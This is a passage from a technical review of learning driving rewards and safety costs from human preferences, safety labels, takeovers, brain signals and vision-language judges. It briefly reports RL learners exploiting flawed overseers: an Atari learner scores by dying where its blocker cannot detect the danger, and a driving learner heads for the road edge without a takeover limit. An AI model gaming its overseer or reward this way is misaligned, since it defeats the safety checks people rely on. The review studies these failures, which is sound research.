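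Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of −97 and −98 also give 0.73. Preferences can therefore rank clips but can't show whether either is acceptable. If both clips end in a collision, one is still ranked higher. This is a reason to collect safety labels as well.

The model also assumes that a choice depends only on what the clips show. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) tested this with pairs of CARLA clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and the two in each pair had the same path and duration. Participants' beliefs about the car's capabilities significantly affected their preferences. For example, someone who trusts the car's brakes might accept a shorter gap. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers excluded people who failed to strongly prefer the good driving in attention-check videos. What participants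 are told about the learner can evidently change the labels.

One remedy is to ask people for the reasons behind their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants compare two simulated off-road drives with the same start and goal, then tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) ranks the reasons by severity in a car-racing task. If the reasons include a crash in either clip, only the crash determines how strongly the choice counts, not milder reasons such as driving onto the grass. The learned reward then puts avoiding crashes ahead of covering more track. Participants need to name only the most severe reason, so this adds little work.

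### How one safety label becomes a cost for every step

Safety labels raise a similar problem, because a participant who marks a ten-second clip as unsafe hasn't said which moment was unsafe, but a constrained learning algorithm needs a cost for each step. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, address this with Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF).

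In each round of RLSF, the current policy drives a batch of trips, an evaluator labels some of them, and a classifier learns a cost from all the labels so far. The policy then trains on the simulator's reward and the learned cost, with an adjustable weight on the cost. The evaluator, a person or a program, sees a whole trip and then labels each segment, marking it unsafe if the car was in an unsafe state at any point. Chirra and colleagues chose this strict rule because they expect people to label less consistently if asked to count unsafe moments or go by a general impression.

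Under this rule, a segment is safe only if every step in it is safe:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(\text{segment})=\prod_{t} p_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t)$$

Fitting this formula directly fails for long segments. If the classifier gives each of 500 steps a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that the whole segment is safe is only 0.7 per cent. If it gives each step a 50 per cent chance, as an untrained classifier might, the product is about $10^{-151}$, and the training signal vanishes or explodes.

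Chirra and colleagues instead copy the segment's label to every step in it and train an ordinary classifier on single steps. Many of these copied labels are wrong, because most steps in an unsafe segment are harmless. But harmless steps also appear in safe segments, and dangerous steps never do if the evaluator follows the rule. With enough data, the classifier settles on a simple proportion:

$$\text{estimated chance that a step is safe}=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

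Here $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of times the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. A step gets a cost of 1 if the result is below one half, and 0 otherwise. If steady driving in lane occurs 80 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, the result is 0.73 and the cost is 0. If tailgating occurs only in unsafe segments, it gets a cost of 1. Hard braking might occur 10 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, since it often comes just before a collision. It would then also get a cost of 1, even though braking was the right response.

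With correct labels and enough data, RLSF can therefore mislabel safe steps as dangerous but not dangerous steps as safe, so a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within the limit on the true cost. The resulting policy is overly cautious, and it may remain so because a policy that avoids a harmless situation collects no labels that would correct the error. Raising the cost limit helped in one test, but raising it too far loses the safety guarantee. The guarantee also depends on careful evaluators, because if one overlooks a near miss, the dangerous steps in it count as evidence of safety.

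To save labour, the algorithm shows the evaluator only trips that contain something new. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states usually share a code, and records which codes the labelled trips contain. It sends a new trip to the evaluator if enough of the trip's states have codes that aren't yet on record. Requests therefore become less frequent as the learner encounters fewer new situations. With about 2,000 trips to label, this method worked better than choosing trips at random or those on which the classifier was least certain.

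In driving, however, RLSF needed a very large number of labels. Chirra and colleagues tested it on a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking with oncoming traffic. The untrained policy drove so badly that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment as unsafe, which would have taught the classifier nothing, so they shortened the segments to a single step. Training then required labels for 2,900 to 6,200 trips of up to 100 steps each, or as many as 290,000 to 620,000 judgements. At one judgement per second, a person would need between 80 and 170 hours.

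A script, rather than a person, supplied the labels, using a known cost function that penalised leaving the road, driving backwards, speeding and getting too close to other vehicles. The learner trained on these labels was about as safe as one trained directly on the cost function. This is good evidence that a learner can infer a cost function from labels, but not that people could supply enough of them, and Chirra and colleagues call for experiments with human subjects. Labels for whole trips did work in simpler tasks. A simulated robot that had to circle between two boundaries needed only about 890 of them.

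A learned cost can also be reused to train a different agent. Chirra and colleagues took the cost learned with a simple robot in the circling task and used it to train a four-legged one, without collecting new labels. The four-legged robot crossed the boundaries in 0.18 per cent of its steps, compared with 0.63 per cent when it trained on the true cost, though it also earned less reward. Takeover data would be harder to reuse this way because they consist of commands for one vehicle.

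### How PRESA combines preferences with safety labels

Safe RLHF, an earlier approach that came from language model training, learns a reward model and a cost model, then uses both to train a policy. In driving, small errors in these models can add up over hundreds of steps. Gong and colleagues' method, PRESA (preference and safety alignment), adjusts the policy directly without learning either model.

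It begins with behaviour cloning on all the recorded segments, good and bad. The result is a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. PRESA then scores any segment $\sigma$ by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to choose the recorded actions:

$$g(\sigma)=\sum_t \gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

For preferences, this score takes the place of the total reward in the Bradley-Terry model, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. The substitution rests on a different account of why people choose. Instead of adding up what happened in a clip, they are assumed to judge how good the decisions were. A car in a traffic jam makes little progress however well it drives, so a sum of rewards would undervalue it. The preference loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the participant's choices:

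$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\frac{\exp\left(\alpha\, g(\sigma^+)\right)}{\exp\left(\alpha\, g(\sigma^+)\right)+\exp\left(\alpha\, g(\sigma^-)\right)}$$

Here $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ the other. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to choose each of the 20 actions in the preferred segment, and equally likely to choose those in the other. With $\alpha=0.2$ and no discounting, as in the robot experiments, the difference is $20\times0.2\times\log 2=2.8$. Under the model, the participant's choice then has a probability of 94 per cent.

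The safety labels use the same score with another constant, $\beta$, and compare it with the average over all segments:

$$u(\sigma)=\beta\, g(\sigma)-z,\qquad p(y|\sigma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y\,u(\sigma)}},\qquad L_{\text{safety}}=\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1-p(y|\sigma))\big]$$

The label $y$ is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, and $z$ is the average score. If a segment has $u=2$, its actions are more likely than average under the new policy. If the participant marked that segment safe, $p$ is 0.88 and the loss before weighting is 0.12. If they marked it unsafe, $p$ is 0.12 and the loss is 0.88. Training makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely.

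The weight $w(y)$ compensates for uneven numbers of safe and unsafe segments. In one robot task, 15,955 of 20,000 segments were unsafe. When Gong and colleagues removed the weights, the average cost in four tasks rose from 0.29 to 3.72, on a scale where 1 is the limit.

PRESA then treats safety as a constraint, and minimises the preference loss while keeping the average of $p$ above a threshold $\delta$:

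$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\nu\ge 0}\; L_{\text{pref}}+\nu\,\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}[p(y|\sigma)]\big)$$

This is the Lagrangian form of the problem. The multiplier $\nu$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in ordinary constrained learning and grows while the average is below $\delta$. In practice, the algorithm also applies the weights $w(y)$ to this term.

The threshold $\delta$, however, sets how well the policy must separate safe recordings from unsafe ones. It doesn't directly limit crashes on the road. Across eight robot tasks, raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 made the policy safer, cutting the average cost from 2.54 to 0.81, but it also cut the reward from 0.51 to 0.41. Researchers have to find the right setting by testing.

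Preferences for unsafe drives were also useful. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, reward in the same eight tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. An agent can still learn something about how to drive from a preference for an unsafe drive, if a separate label marks that drive as unsafe.

### PRESA with human and synthetic labels

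Most of the evidence for PRESA comes from synthetic labels on 10,000 pairs of segments per task. Software marked the segment with the higher total reward as preferred, and marked a segment as safe if its cost stayed below a limit scaled to its length. PRESA stayed within the cost limit in all nine MetaDrive tasks. An algorithm with direct access to the true reward and cost earned more reward but exceeded the limit in two of them. PRESA did less well in SafetyGym, a set of simulated robot tasks, where its average cost over all 21 tasks was 1.23. In a short version of their paper, Gong and colleagues describe PRESA as relying "only on human feedback" in these benchmarks, although software computed every label.

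The study with human labels used an intersection and a U-turn in highway-env. Participants compared pairs of segments on task completion, marked each segment safe or unsafe, and gave a "general preference" that took both into account. Gong and colleagues collected the three kinds of feedback in separate runs and shuffled the segments each time to minimize the influence of one answer on the next. They also trained a policy on the general preferences alone. Evaluators then judged ten drives per method across three random seeds, without knowing which method had produced each drive.

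| Method | Reward in MetaDrive (synthetic labels) | Cost in MetaDrive (limit 1) | Task completion in highway-env (human labels, PRESA = 1) | Drives judged safe in highway-env |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRESA | 0.32 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 85% |
| Safe RLHF | 0.37 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 63% |
| General preferences only | not tested | not tested | 0.91 | 77% |

PRESA was safer than Safe RLHF with both human and synthetic labels. The tasks and measures differed between the two kinds of label, so the results can't be compared much further. Nobody trained PRESA on both for the same road, so it is unclear how much worse it does when people provide the labels instead of a script. Gong and colleagues do not report how many people gave labels or how many pairs they judged.

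PRESA's advantage over the policy trained on general preferences is small. At the intersection, evaluators judged 87 per cent of PRESA's drives safe, compared with 80 per cent of the other policy's. If each method had ten drives per seed, this is a difference of two drives in thirty. PRESA also received three labels for each pair, one for preference and two for safety, while the other policy received one. The extra labels could explain the gain just as well as the separation of preference from safety could.

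The number of pairs determines the human effort. In the eight robot tasks, PRESA did almost as well with 2,000 pairs as with 10,000, but 100 were too few. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had three participants make 2,000 comparisons between two-second clips, which took about ten hours, or 18 seconds per comparison. HACO's takeover sessions lasted 50 minutes. The tasks differ, but easy judgements evidently don't guarantee less human effort in total.

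Ranking several clips at once may reduce the work. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), domain experts ranked groups of driving videos, and the researchers converted the rankings into pairs. A ranking of five videos gives ten pairs, but they are not independent judgements.

### Brain responses as a reward

Zhuang and colleagues collected the 2,000 comparisons as a baseline for a method that requires no judgements from people. They recorded electroencephalograms (EEG), which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They looked for the P3, a positive peak about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising or demanding event.

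The study recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, excluding the others for motion sickness or lack of engagement. Participants drove in CARLA with a virtual reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals. They followed a car that braked without warning, at a random time four to seven seconds after the previous event, and they believed that another car was close behind. In control sessions, software handled the accelerator and brake, and participants only steered.

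The P3 was significantly larger when participants had to brake themselves. Its timing was also related to how quickly they braked, but the evidence for this is weak. Zhuang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.044 without giving the strength of the correlation.

They then trained a network to predict from images of the road whether a scene would produce a large response. They set the boundary between large and small responses at 1.7 microvolts so that each group contained half the trials. The network was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The trained network replaced the participants, so nobody had to wear electrodes while the learner practised.

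The learner controlled only the accelerator and brake. At each step, it lost up to one point according to the predicted probability of a large P3. It also lost 100 points for a collision and one for standing almost still, and received a reward for keeping a suitable gap. At a predicted probability of 0.9, it would take 111 steps for the P3 penalty to equal one collision. The driving score in the results is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision:

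| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted P3 as a penalty | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |
| Human preference labels | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Behaviour cloning | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Constrained learning with collisions as cost | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (TD3) | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |

Zhuang and colleagues trained five models per method and tested them in a town not used for training. In emergency braking, the P3 penalty raised the score by 63 points over standard reinforcement learning, too much to attribute to chance variation between runs. Its 13-point advantage over preference labels is much smaller than the spread among either method's five models. In the left turn, even the 12-point gain over standard reinforcement learning is uncertain.

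It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the brain data. The network predicts the P3 from images, and may have just learned to recognise a braking car or a short gap. Researchers could test this by training the same network on labels that mark when the car in front brakes, and using its output as the penalty. Zhuang and colleagues did not include this comparison.

The P3 also increases with surprise, task difficulty and effort, so it isn't a measure of danger. In the control sessions, the car in front still braked, but participants who didn't have to respond showed a smaller P3. A learner penalised for predicted P3 might therefore avoid merges that are safe but demanding. Because Zhuang and colleagues recorded the signal while participants were driving, it reflects the participants' reactions to a scene rather than their opinion of how the learner handled it.

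Other bodily signals have the same problem of interpretation. In *Utilizing Human Feedback in Autonomous Driving*, Savari and Choe (2022) trained a learner in CARLA on the direction of a person's head, because drivers turn their heads into a bend. Drivers do this without deliberate effort, but head direction mainly indicates where the road goes, and a driver may also turn to check a side street.

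### Learning what drivers want from their corrections

A correction with the pedals can also serve as a judgement of how the car was driving. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested this with 43 participants in a simulator on a moving platform. The driving function controlled only speed, which it planned for each point on a known route. Participants could change the speed with the pedals or by adjusting the set speed.

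The researchers did not want the function to copy pedal corrections exactly, because people tend to respond late and then too strongly. The algorithm therefore extends each correction backwards along the road:

$$d_i'=d_i-0.5\,(d_n-d_i)$$

$d_i$ is a point in the correction and $d_n$ is its end. A correction between 100 and 140 metres along the route would now begin at 80 metres and still end at 140. The start can move back by at most three seconds of driving, and by less near sharp bends. The algorithm then averages the driver's speed with the planned speed and smooths the result. If the plan was 80 km/h and the driver wanted 90, the next drive uses 85. If the driver accelerates to 90 again, the drive after that uses 87.5. Changes to the set speed take effect in full. This procedure is much simpler than reinforcement learning and uses no reward or neural network.

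Participants first drove with the fixed function and then with the adaptive one, which had learned from their earlier corrections. General satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 on a five-point scale, an improvement of 0.7 standard deviations of the individual differences. Satisfaction with the speeds rose more, from 3.06 to 4.14. The share of driving time with an active correction fell from 55 to 23 per cent. Counting only pedal corrections, it fell from 22 to 12 per cent.

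Everyone used the two functions in the same order, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from getting used to the simulator. Corrections also fell partly because the fixed function did not carry each change to the set speed over to the next drive, whereas the adaptive one did, and only new changes counted. That still saved participants work, but it is weaker evidence that the function had learned what they wanted. Six of the 43 participants were less satisfied with the adaptive function overall. Several who preferred the fixed one liked the new speeds better but objected that the car did not explain them.

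These corrections were mostly about comfort and taste. In an earlier study of the same function on real roads, drivers most often intervened to adjust the speed when no other traffic was involved. One driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two successive speed limits, and explained afterward that the car should have slowed down later and more smoothly. An algorithm that treated each correction as a sign of danger would have learned that slowing down for a speed limit is unsafe.

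Learning from such corrections can make driving less safe. The fixed function never exceeded the speed limit, but the adaptive one could if the driver had previously accelerated at the same place. Schwager and colleagues measured satisfaction and corrections, but not crashes or near misses. The function also learned from accidental corrections, which participants found irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues therefore recommend classifying corrections by their cause and learning only from those a driver repeats at the same place over several drives.

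## The case for software experts in place of people

Li and colleagues ran each method they compared with HACO only once, with one participant, so differences in their results may come from the methods, the drivers or chance. With a software expert, researchers can repeat every run with as many random seeds as they want. The expert applies the same standard to each method and doesn't tire or improve with practice, and anyone with the code can repeat the experiment with the same expert. These are strong reasons to prefer software for comparing algorithms, provided algorithms that learn well from software also learn well from people.

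### A blocker trained on human decisions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues replaced a human supervisor with software partway through training a learner to play Atari games. One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle in Pong into a forbidden zone. The game received a safe action instead, and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier on the record of which actions the supervisor had blocked, and the classifier supervised the learner for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

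In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner caused no catastrophes. The Pong blocker also worked with other learners, including one that had previously earned points for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the player can die in more varied ways, deaths fell from 5 per 1,000 frames without supervision to 1 per 10,000. An earlier version of that blocker had failed after 16 million frames, when the learner began scoring extra points by dying in a corner of the screen where the blocker did not detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths. A blocker can thus reproduce its supervisor's mistakes, and a learner that trains for long enough may exploit them.

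The human time needed to train a blocker is

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In Pong this came to $0.8\times166\times120$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A learner that already avoided the zone fairly well would attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. This is a serious problem for driving, where a competent learner seldom comes close to a crash.

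### An expert trained in the simulator

Reinforcement learning can produce a software expert without human data. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) built one in MetaDrive for EGPO, the forerunner of HACO. They trained it with a version of proximal policy optimisation that puts an adjustable weight on crashes. They also doubled the penalty for a crash, added penalties for dangerous actions, and used large batches of 160,000 steps. The expert reached its destination on 86 per cent of test trips.

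The expert takes over when the probability it gives to the learner's action $a$ in state $s$ falls below a threshold, written $\mathcal{E}(a|s)<\eta$. (Strictly, $\mathcal{E}$ is a probability density, because steering and throttle are continuous.) Performance declined when Peng and colleagues raised $\eta$ above 0.05, because the learner had little freedom to explore. They also tried a simpler rule, with the expert taking over when the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. The learner's success rate was 57 per cent under this rule, compared with 85 per cent under the probability rule.

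The EGPO learner trained on the simulator's reward, with a limit on takeovers. Without the limit, it drove straight for the edge of the road and never completed a test trip, the same exploit that later appeared in HACO. A flaw like this doesn't depend on who the teacher is, so a software expert can expose it before any person has to drive. The full method matched the expert's success rate and was safer, with 0.56 crashes per test trip compared with the expert's 1.26.

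Each run lasted about 200,000 steps, which Peng and colleagues equate to 11 hours of driving. Five runs would have taken a human participant 55 hours, and the researchers tested at least seven other versions of the method. Two of these used weaker experts, saved partway through the expert's own training, with success rates of 60 and 30 per cent. The researchers could not have recruited human drivers whose skill was known so precisely. Learners trained with the weaker experts crashed more during training and earned less reward afterwards.

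Knowing the expert's failure rate also makes it possible to calculate a limit on the danger during training:

$$\hat{V}\le\epsilon\,h\,(1+1/\eta+\gamma h K_\eta)$$

$h$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. $\hat{V}$ is the expected number of failures, discounted like a reward, $\epsilon$ is the highest chance that the expert acts unsafely at any step, and $K_\eta$ measures how large a range of actions the expert accepts. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, $\eta$ is 0.05, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the accepted actions fill a quarter of the possible range, so that $K_\eta=1$. The limit is then $0.01\times120=1.2$ failures, compared with 0.01 for the expert driving alone. The formula correctly implies that a safer expert makes training safer, but it is too loose to guarantee much. For a human participant, $\epsilon$ would also be unknown.

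Judging recorded drives requires even less machinery, since a script can supply synthetic labels, as in most of the tests of PRESA.

### When should the learner ask for help?

In EGPO, HACO and PVP, the expert checks every action. This takes a program very little computation, but a person has to watch the whole session. Some researchers have therefore let the learner decide when to request a takeover, usually based on its own uncertainty.

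Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained several neural networks on the same expert data and used their disagreement to measure the learner's uncertainty. The learner may act only if its uncertainty is below one threshold and the distance between its action and the expert's is below another. The reasoning is that experts avoid danger, so a situation missing from their data is more likely to be dangerous. Menda and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum and a simulated running robot. The distance check requires the expert's action, and *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the expert as supplying one at every time step, which is easy for a program but tiring for a person.

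A familiar situation can also be difficult, so *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added an estimate of risk, equal to one minus the learner's estimated chance of completing the task. The learner requests help if either novelty or risk is high. The researcher chooses a budget for requests, say 1 per cent of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that 1 per cent of the states visited so far lie above it. Ten participants used the method to supervise three simulated robot arms at once. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 when participants had to watch all three and decide when to step in.

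Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that uncertainty is a poor guide to when a person would take over. In one of their MetaDrive examples, the car in front turned suddenly and a takeover was needed, but the networks agreed with one another and no request followed. In another, the networks disagreed on a bend that the learner could already handle. Their adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM) instead learns to predict takeovers. It begins with a rule for when the expert would step in:

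$$f(a_r,a_h)=1\ \text{ if }\ \|a_r-a_h\|^2>\epsilon,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $a_r$ is the learner's action and $a_h$ is the expert's. The threshold $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the failure rate above) is the average squared difference between the two in the data collected at the start. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05, and the learner chooses (0.1, 0.5) for steering and acceleration while the expert chooses (−0.2, 0.4). The squared difference is $0.09+0.01=0.10$, which is above the threshold, so the expert takes over. Unlike HACO's cosine cost, this rule counts braking too gently as a difference from the expert's action.

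However, the rule treats a given difference in steering the same way on an empty road as beside a lorry. Menda and colleagues had criticised a single threshold on action differences as too strict far from danger and too lenient close to it. Hoque and colleagues made a similar objection.

A neural network, $Q^I$, then learns to predict the rule without access to the expert's action:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q^I(s,a_h)+1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[f(a_r,a_h)\,(Q^I(s,a_r)-1)^2\big]$$

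The states $s$ come from the expert's demonstrations. The labels are PVP's with the signs reversed, so the expert's action has a value of −1 and the learner's has +1 if it differs too much from the expert's. A high value means a takeover is likely. Temporal-difference learning spreads these values to earlier states, which lets the learner request help before trouble starts. When Cai and colleagues removed this step, the success rate fell from 82 to 57 per cent.

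The learner hands control to the expert when $Q^I(s,a_r)$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$. The threshold is set so that a share $\delta$ of the states in the learner's driving record have values above it. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent and 1,000 recorded steps, $\beta$ lies just below the 50 highest values. The expert drives until the learner's action is close to its own again, and the learner trains by cloning the expert's actions.

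Cai and colleagues report that requests decline as the learner improves. The threshold $\beta$ alone can't produce this decline, because if every value falls by 0.5, so does $\beta$, and the same 50 states remain above it. Requests become rarer only if the learner's new driving contains fewer difficult states than its record does. Takeovers can also get shorter, since a better learner's actions match the expert's sooner.

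### What AIM achieved with 2,000 expert steps

Cai and colleagues compared AIM with five other methods in MetaDrive, using 50 maps for training and 50 for testing. They ran each method with five random seeds and took the best checkpoint from each run. Each method was limited to 2,000 expert-involved steps, meaning steps that required the expert's attention.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps the expert drove | Total steps | Success rate |
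|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | nobody | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| Human-gated DAgger | expert | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| PVP | expert | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | learner | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | learner | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| AIM | learner | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

The software expert scored 0.84. AIM's lead is much larger than the variation between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.06 for AIM and PVP and 0.03 for Thrifty-DAgger. The comparison with Thrifty-DAgger is the most informative, because both learners asked for help and received about the same number of expert actions. AIM evidently asked for help in more useful places. On a simple test road, its requests after 2,000 steps were all near traffic cones and a roadblock, while Thrifty-DAgger's learner asked for help along most of the road.

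The comparison with PVP is harder to interpret. With PVP the expert watches all the time, so every step counts towards the budget, and training stopped after 2,000 steps. That is 200 seconds of driving, a twentieth of what participants supervised in PVP's original MetaDrive tests. In the same comparison, AIM's learner drove almost four times as far as PVP's and received nearly five times as many expert actions. Cai and colleagues state that they trained the policy in every interactive method by cloning, to isolate the effect of when each one gets help. If this included PVP, it ran without the value learning it depends on.

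The budget measures human effort fairly only if the expert can do something else between requests. A person who has to respond within a tenth of a second must watch all 7,700 steps, and by that count AIM needs more attention than PVP. The simulator could pause until the person is ready, but each pause takes time. Hoque and colleagues count this in their formula for the supervisor's burden:

$$B=C\times(L+I)$$

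The total expert time is $C(L + I)$, where $C$ is the number of requests, $L$ is the time lost in switching to and from the task, and $I$ is the length of a takeover. For a program, $L$ is zero, so fifty takeovers of ten steps each use 500 steps of expert time. If a person needs three seconds, or 30 steps, to take in the scene, the same takeovers use 2,000. Cai and colleagues report how long the expert drove but not the number of requests, so this total can't be calculated for AIM.

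No people took part in any of these experiments. Cai and colleagues explain that sessions with participants take a long time and give results that vary considerably between trials. The first reason is weak for this comparison, because the five interactive methods, with five seeds each, total about 124,000 steps, or less than three and a half hours of driving at ten steps a second. Variation is a better reason, though anyone designing a method for people would eventually need to know how much results vary. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of human experiments is a limitation, as is their assumption that the expert always acts correctly.

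### The cost of having an expert

The expert in the AIM experiments needed 20 million simulator steps, equivalent to 23 days of non-stop driving, before it could teach the learner. This computing time is needed only once, and other researchers can reuse the trained expert. But the learner drove slightly worse than a policy that Cai and colleagues already had. Such an experiment is useful mainly as preparation for experiments with human teachers.

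The expert also had to train on a known reward and cost. Such an expert is therefore available only for tasks that somebody has already specified, and a learner could train on the same reward and cost directly. The main argument for takeovers is that people can convey what they want when nobody can write it down. Experiments with an expert trained on a written reward can't test that argument.

The expert's reactions are also unrealistic, because it compares actions and takes over within the same step. In HACO, a fixed penalty for each takeover failed, apparently because participants stepped in after the learner had begun to correct itself. Tests with an expert that reacts without delay might never have revealed this problem. A trained policy also tends to handle a given situation the same way each time, so PVP's labels would not cancel each other out as they can with a less consistent participant.

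The five seeds also involve only one teacher, so they show how much AIM's results vary by chance with this expert, but not how much they would vary between people. Training several experts with different rewards would add some variety, but each would need another 20 million steps if it took as long to train as the first.

### Modelling when people step in

A more realistic expert could imitate people's timing. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE* (2025), model the decision to intervene as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do:

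$$P(\text{takeover})=\Phi\big(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat{\pi}}[Q(s,a')]-c\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of an action, $\hat{\pi}$ is the person's mental picture of the robot's policy, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference in value minus the effort into a probability. If the person's action is worth two points more than the robot's expected action and the effort is one, the chance of a takeover is $\Phi(1)=0.84$. If the effort is three, it is 0.16. AIM's rule, by contrast, counts a harmless difference between the two actions as much as a dangerous one of the same size.

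Korkmaz and Bıyık used this model to simulate human takeovers in a lunar lander game and three robot-arm tasks, and their learning algorithm used the same model to interpret those takeovers. The algorithm performed best or joint best in all four tasks, but it had an advantage over the other methods because the simulated people behaved exactly as it assumed. Testing every method with the same software expert can therefore still favour the one that shares the expert's assumptions.

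MILE was also tested with people. When a person supervised a real robot arm, the robot learned to fit a block through a hole 80 per cent of the time after four short rounds, while the rival methods improved little. In a study with ten participants, MILE's model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention. The model considers only the current moment, so it does not account for people who wait to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. Saunders and colleagues had doubted that software could simulate how people change their strategy as they interact with an AI system, and MILE does not attempt this. Nobody has yet shown that the model predicts takeovers in driving.

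### Language models as judges of driving

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could remove the need for a written reward. In the simplest version, a researcher describes good or bad driving in a sentence, and the reward is the similarity between that sentence and the camera image:

$$r_t=\text{sim}\big(f_I(o_t),f_L(l)\big)$$

The functions $f_I$ and $f_L$ convert the image $o_t$ and the sentence $l$ into lists of numbers that can be compared. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines this fast comparison with a larger model that analyses the scene and writes descriptions to suit it. The larger model is too slow to run at every step, so the software computes rewards separately while the learner continues to drive. This delay hardly matters for a reward but would rule out emergency takeovers. *DriveReward* (2026) uses a much smaller model, with about a billion parameters, that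 gives a planned path both a reward and a written assessment. It has an extra geometry component to help it recognise when a path leaves the drivable area.

Other researchers use a language model to supply preference labels. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Waymo on recorded road drives. A driving model proposed 12 paths for each scene, and a vision-language model with no special training chose the best from camera images and overhead drawings. Pairing the chosen path with each rejected one gave 11 preference pairs per scene, and the driving model then trained on these pairs with a preference loss like PRESA's. The driving model's score against held-out human ratings rose by 12 per cent, and it did better than a model trained to copy the path that people had rated highest. This is good evidence that such labels can be useful, at least for choosing between paths that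 a competent model has proposed.

Deciding whether a drive is acceptable appears to be harder. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements on 33,577 two-second clips of people driving. They chose clips that a standard set of rules scored poorly and asked whether the driving was still reasonable in context, for example when a driver left the lane to get round an obstacle. They measured each judge by how often it scored a randomly chosen reasonable clip above a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

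| Judge | Reasonable clip scored higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no special training | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1, no special training | 57% |
| Standard rules | 58% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 79% |

GPT-5.4 judged at most 77 per cent of the test clips correctly. A judge that approved every clip would do as well, because 77 per cent of them were reasonable. These figures probably understate what a current model could do with ordinary driving, since the clips were selected to be difficult and stronger general models have now appeared.

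DriveJudge performs better because its language model doesn't assign the score itself. It decides which of seven rules apply to the scene, and ordinary code then calculates how well the car kept to them:

$$S=\frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

Each rule $m$ has a score $s_m$ and a weight $w_m$, and $g_m$ is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a car passes an obstacle without a collision and makes good progress, but leaves its lane. With three equally weighted rules, it scores 0.67. If the model sets $g_m$ to 0 for the lane rule, the score is 1.

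The model learned from human judgements when to set rules aside. If people had called a clip reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, Sun and colleagues treated that rule as irrelevant to the scene. The model therefore still depends on people, but their labels can be reused for any number of later drives, much like the human decisions used to train the Atari blocker.

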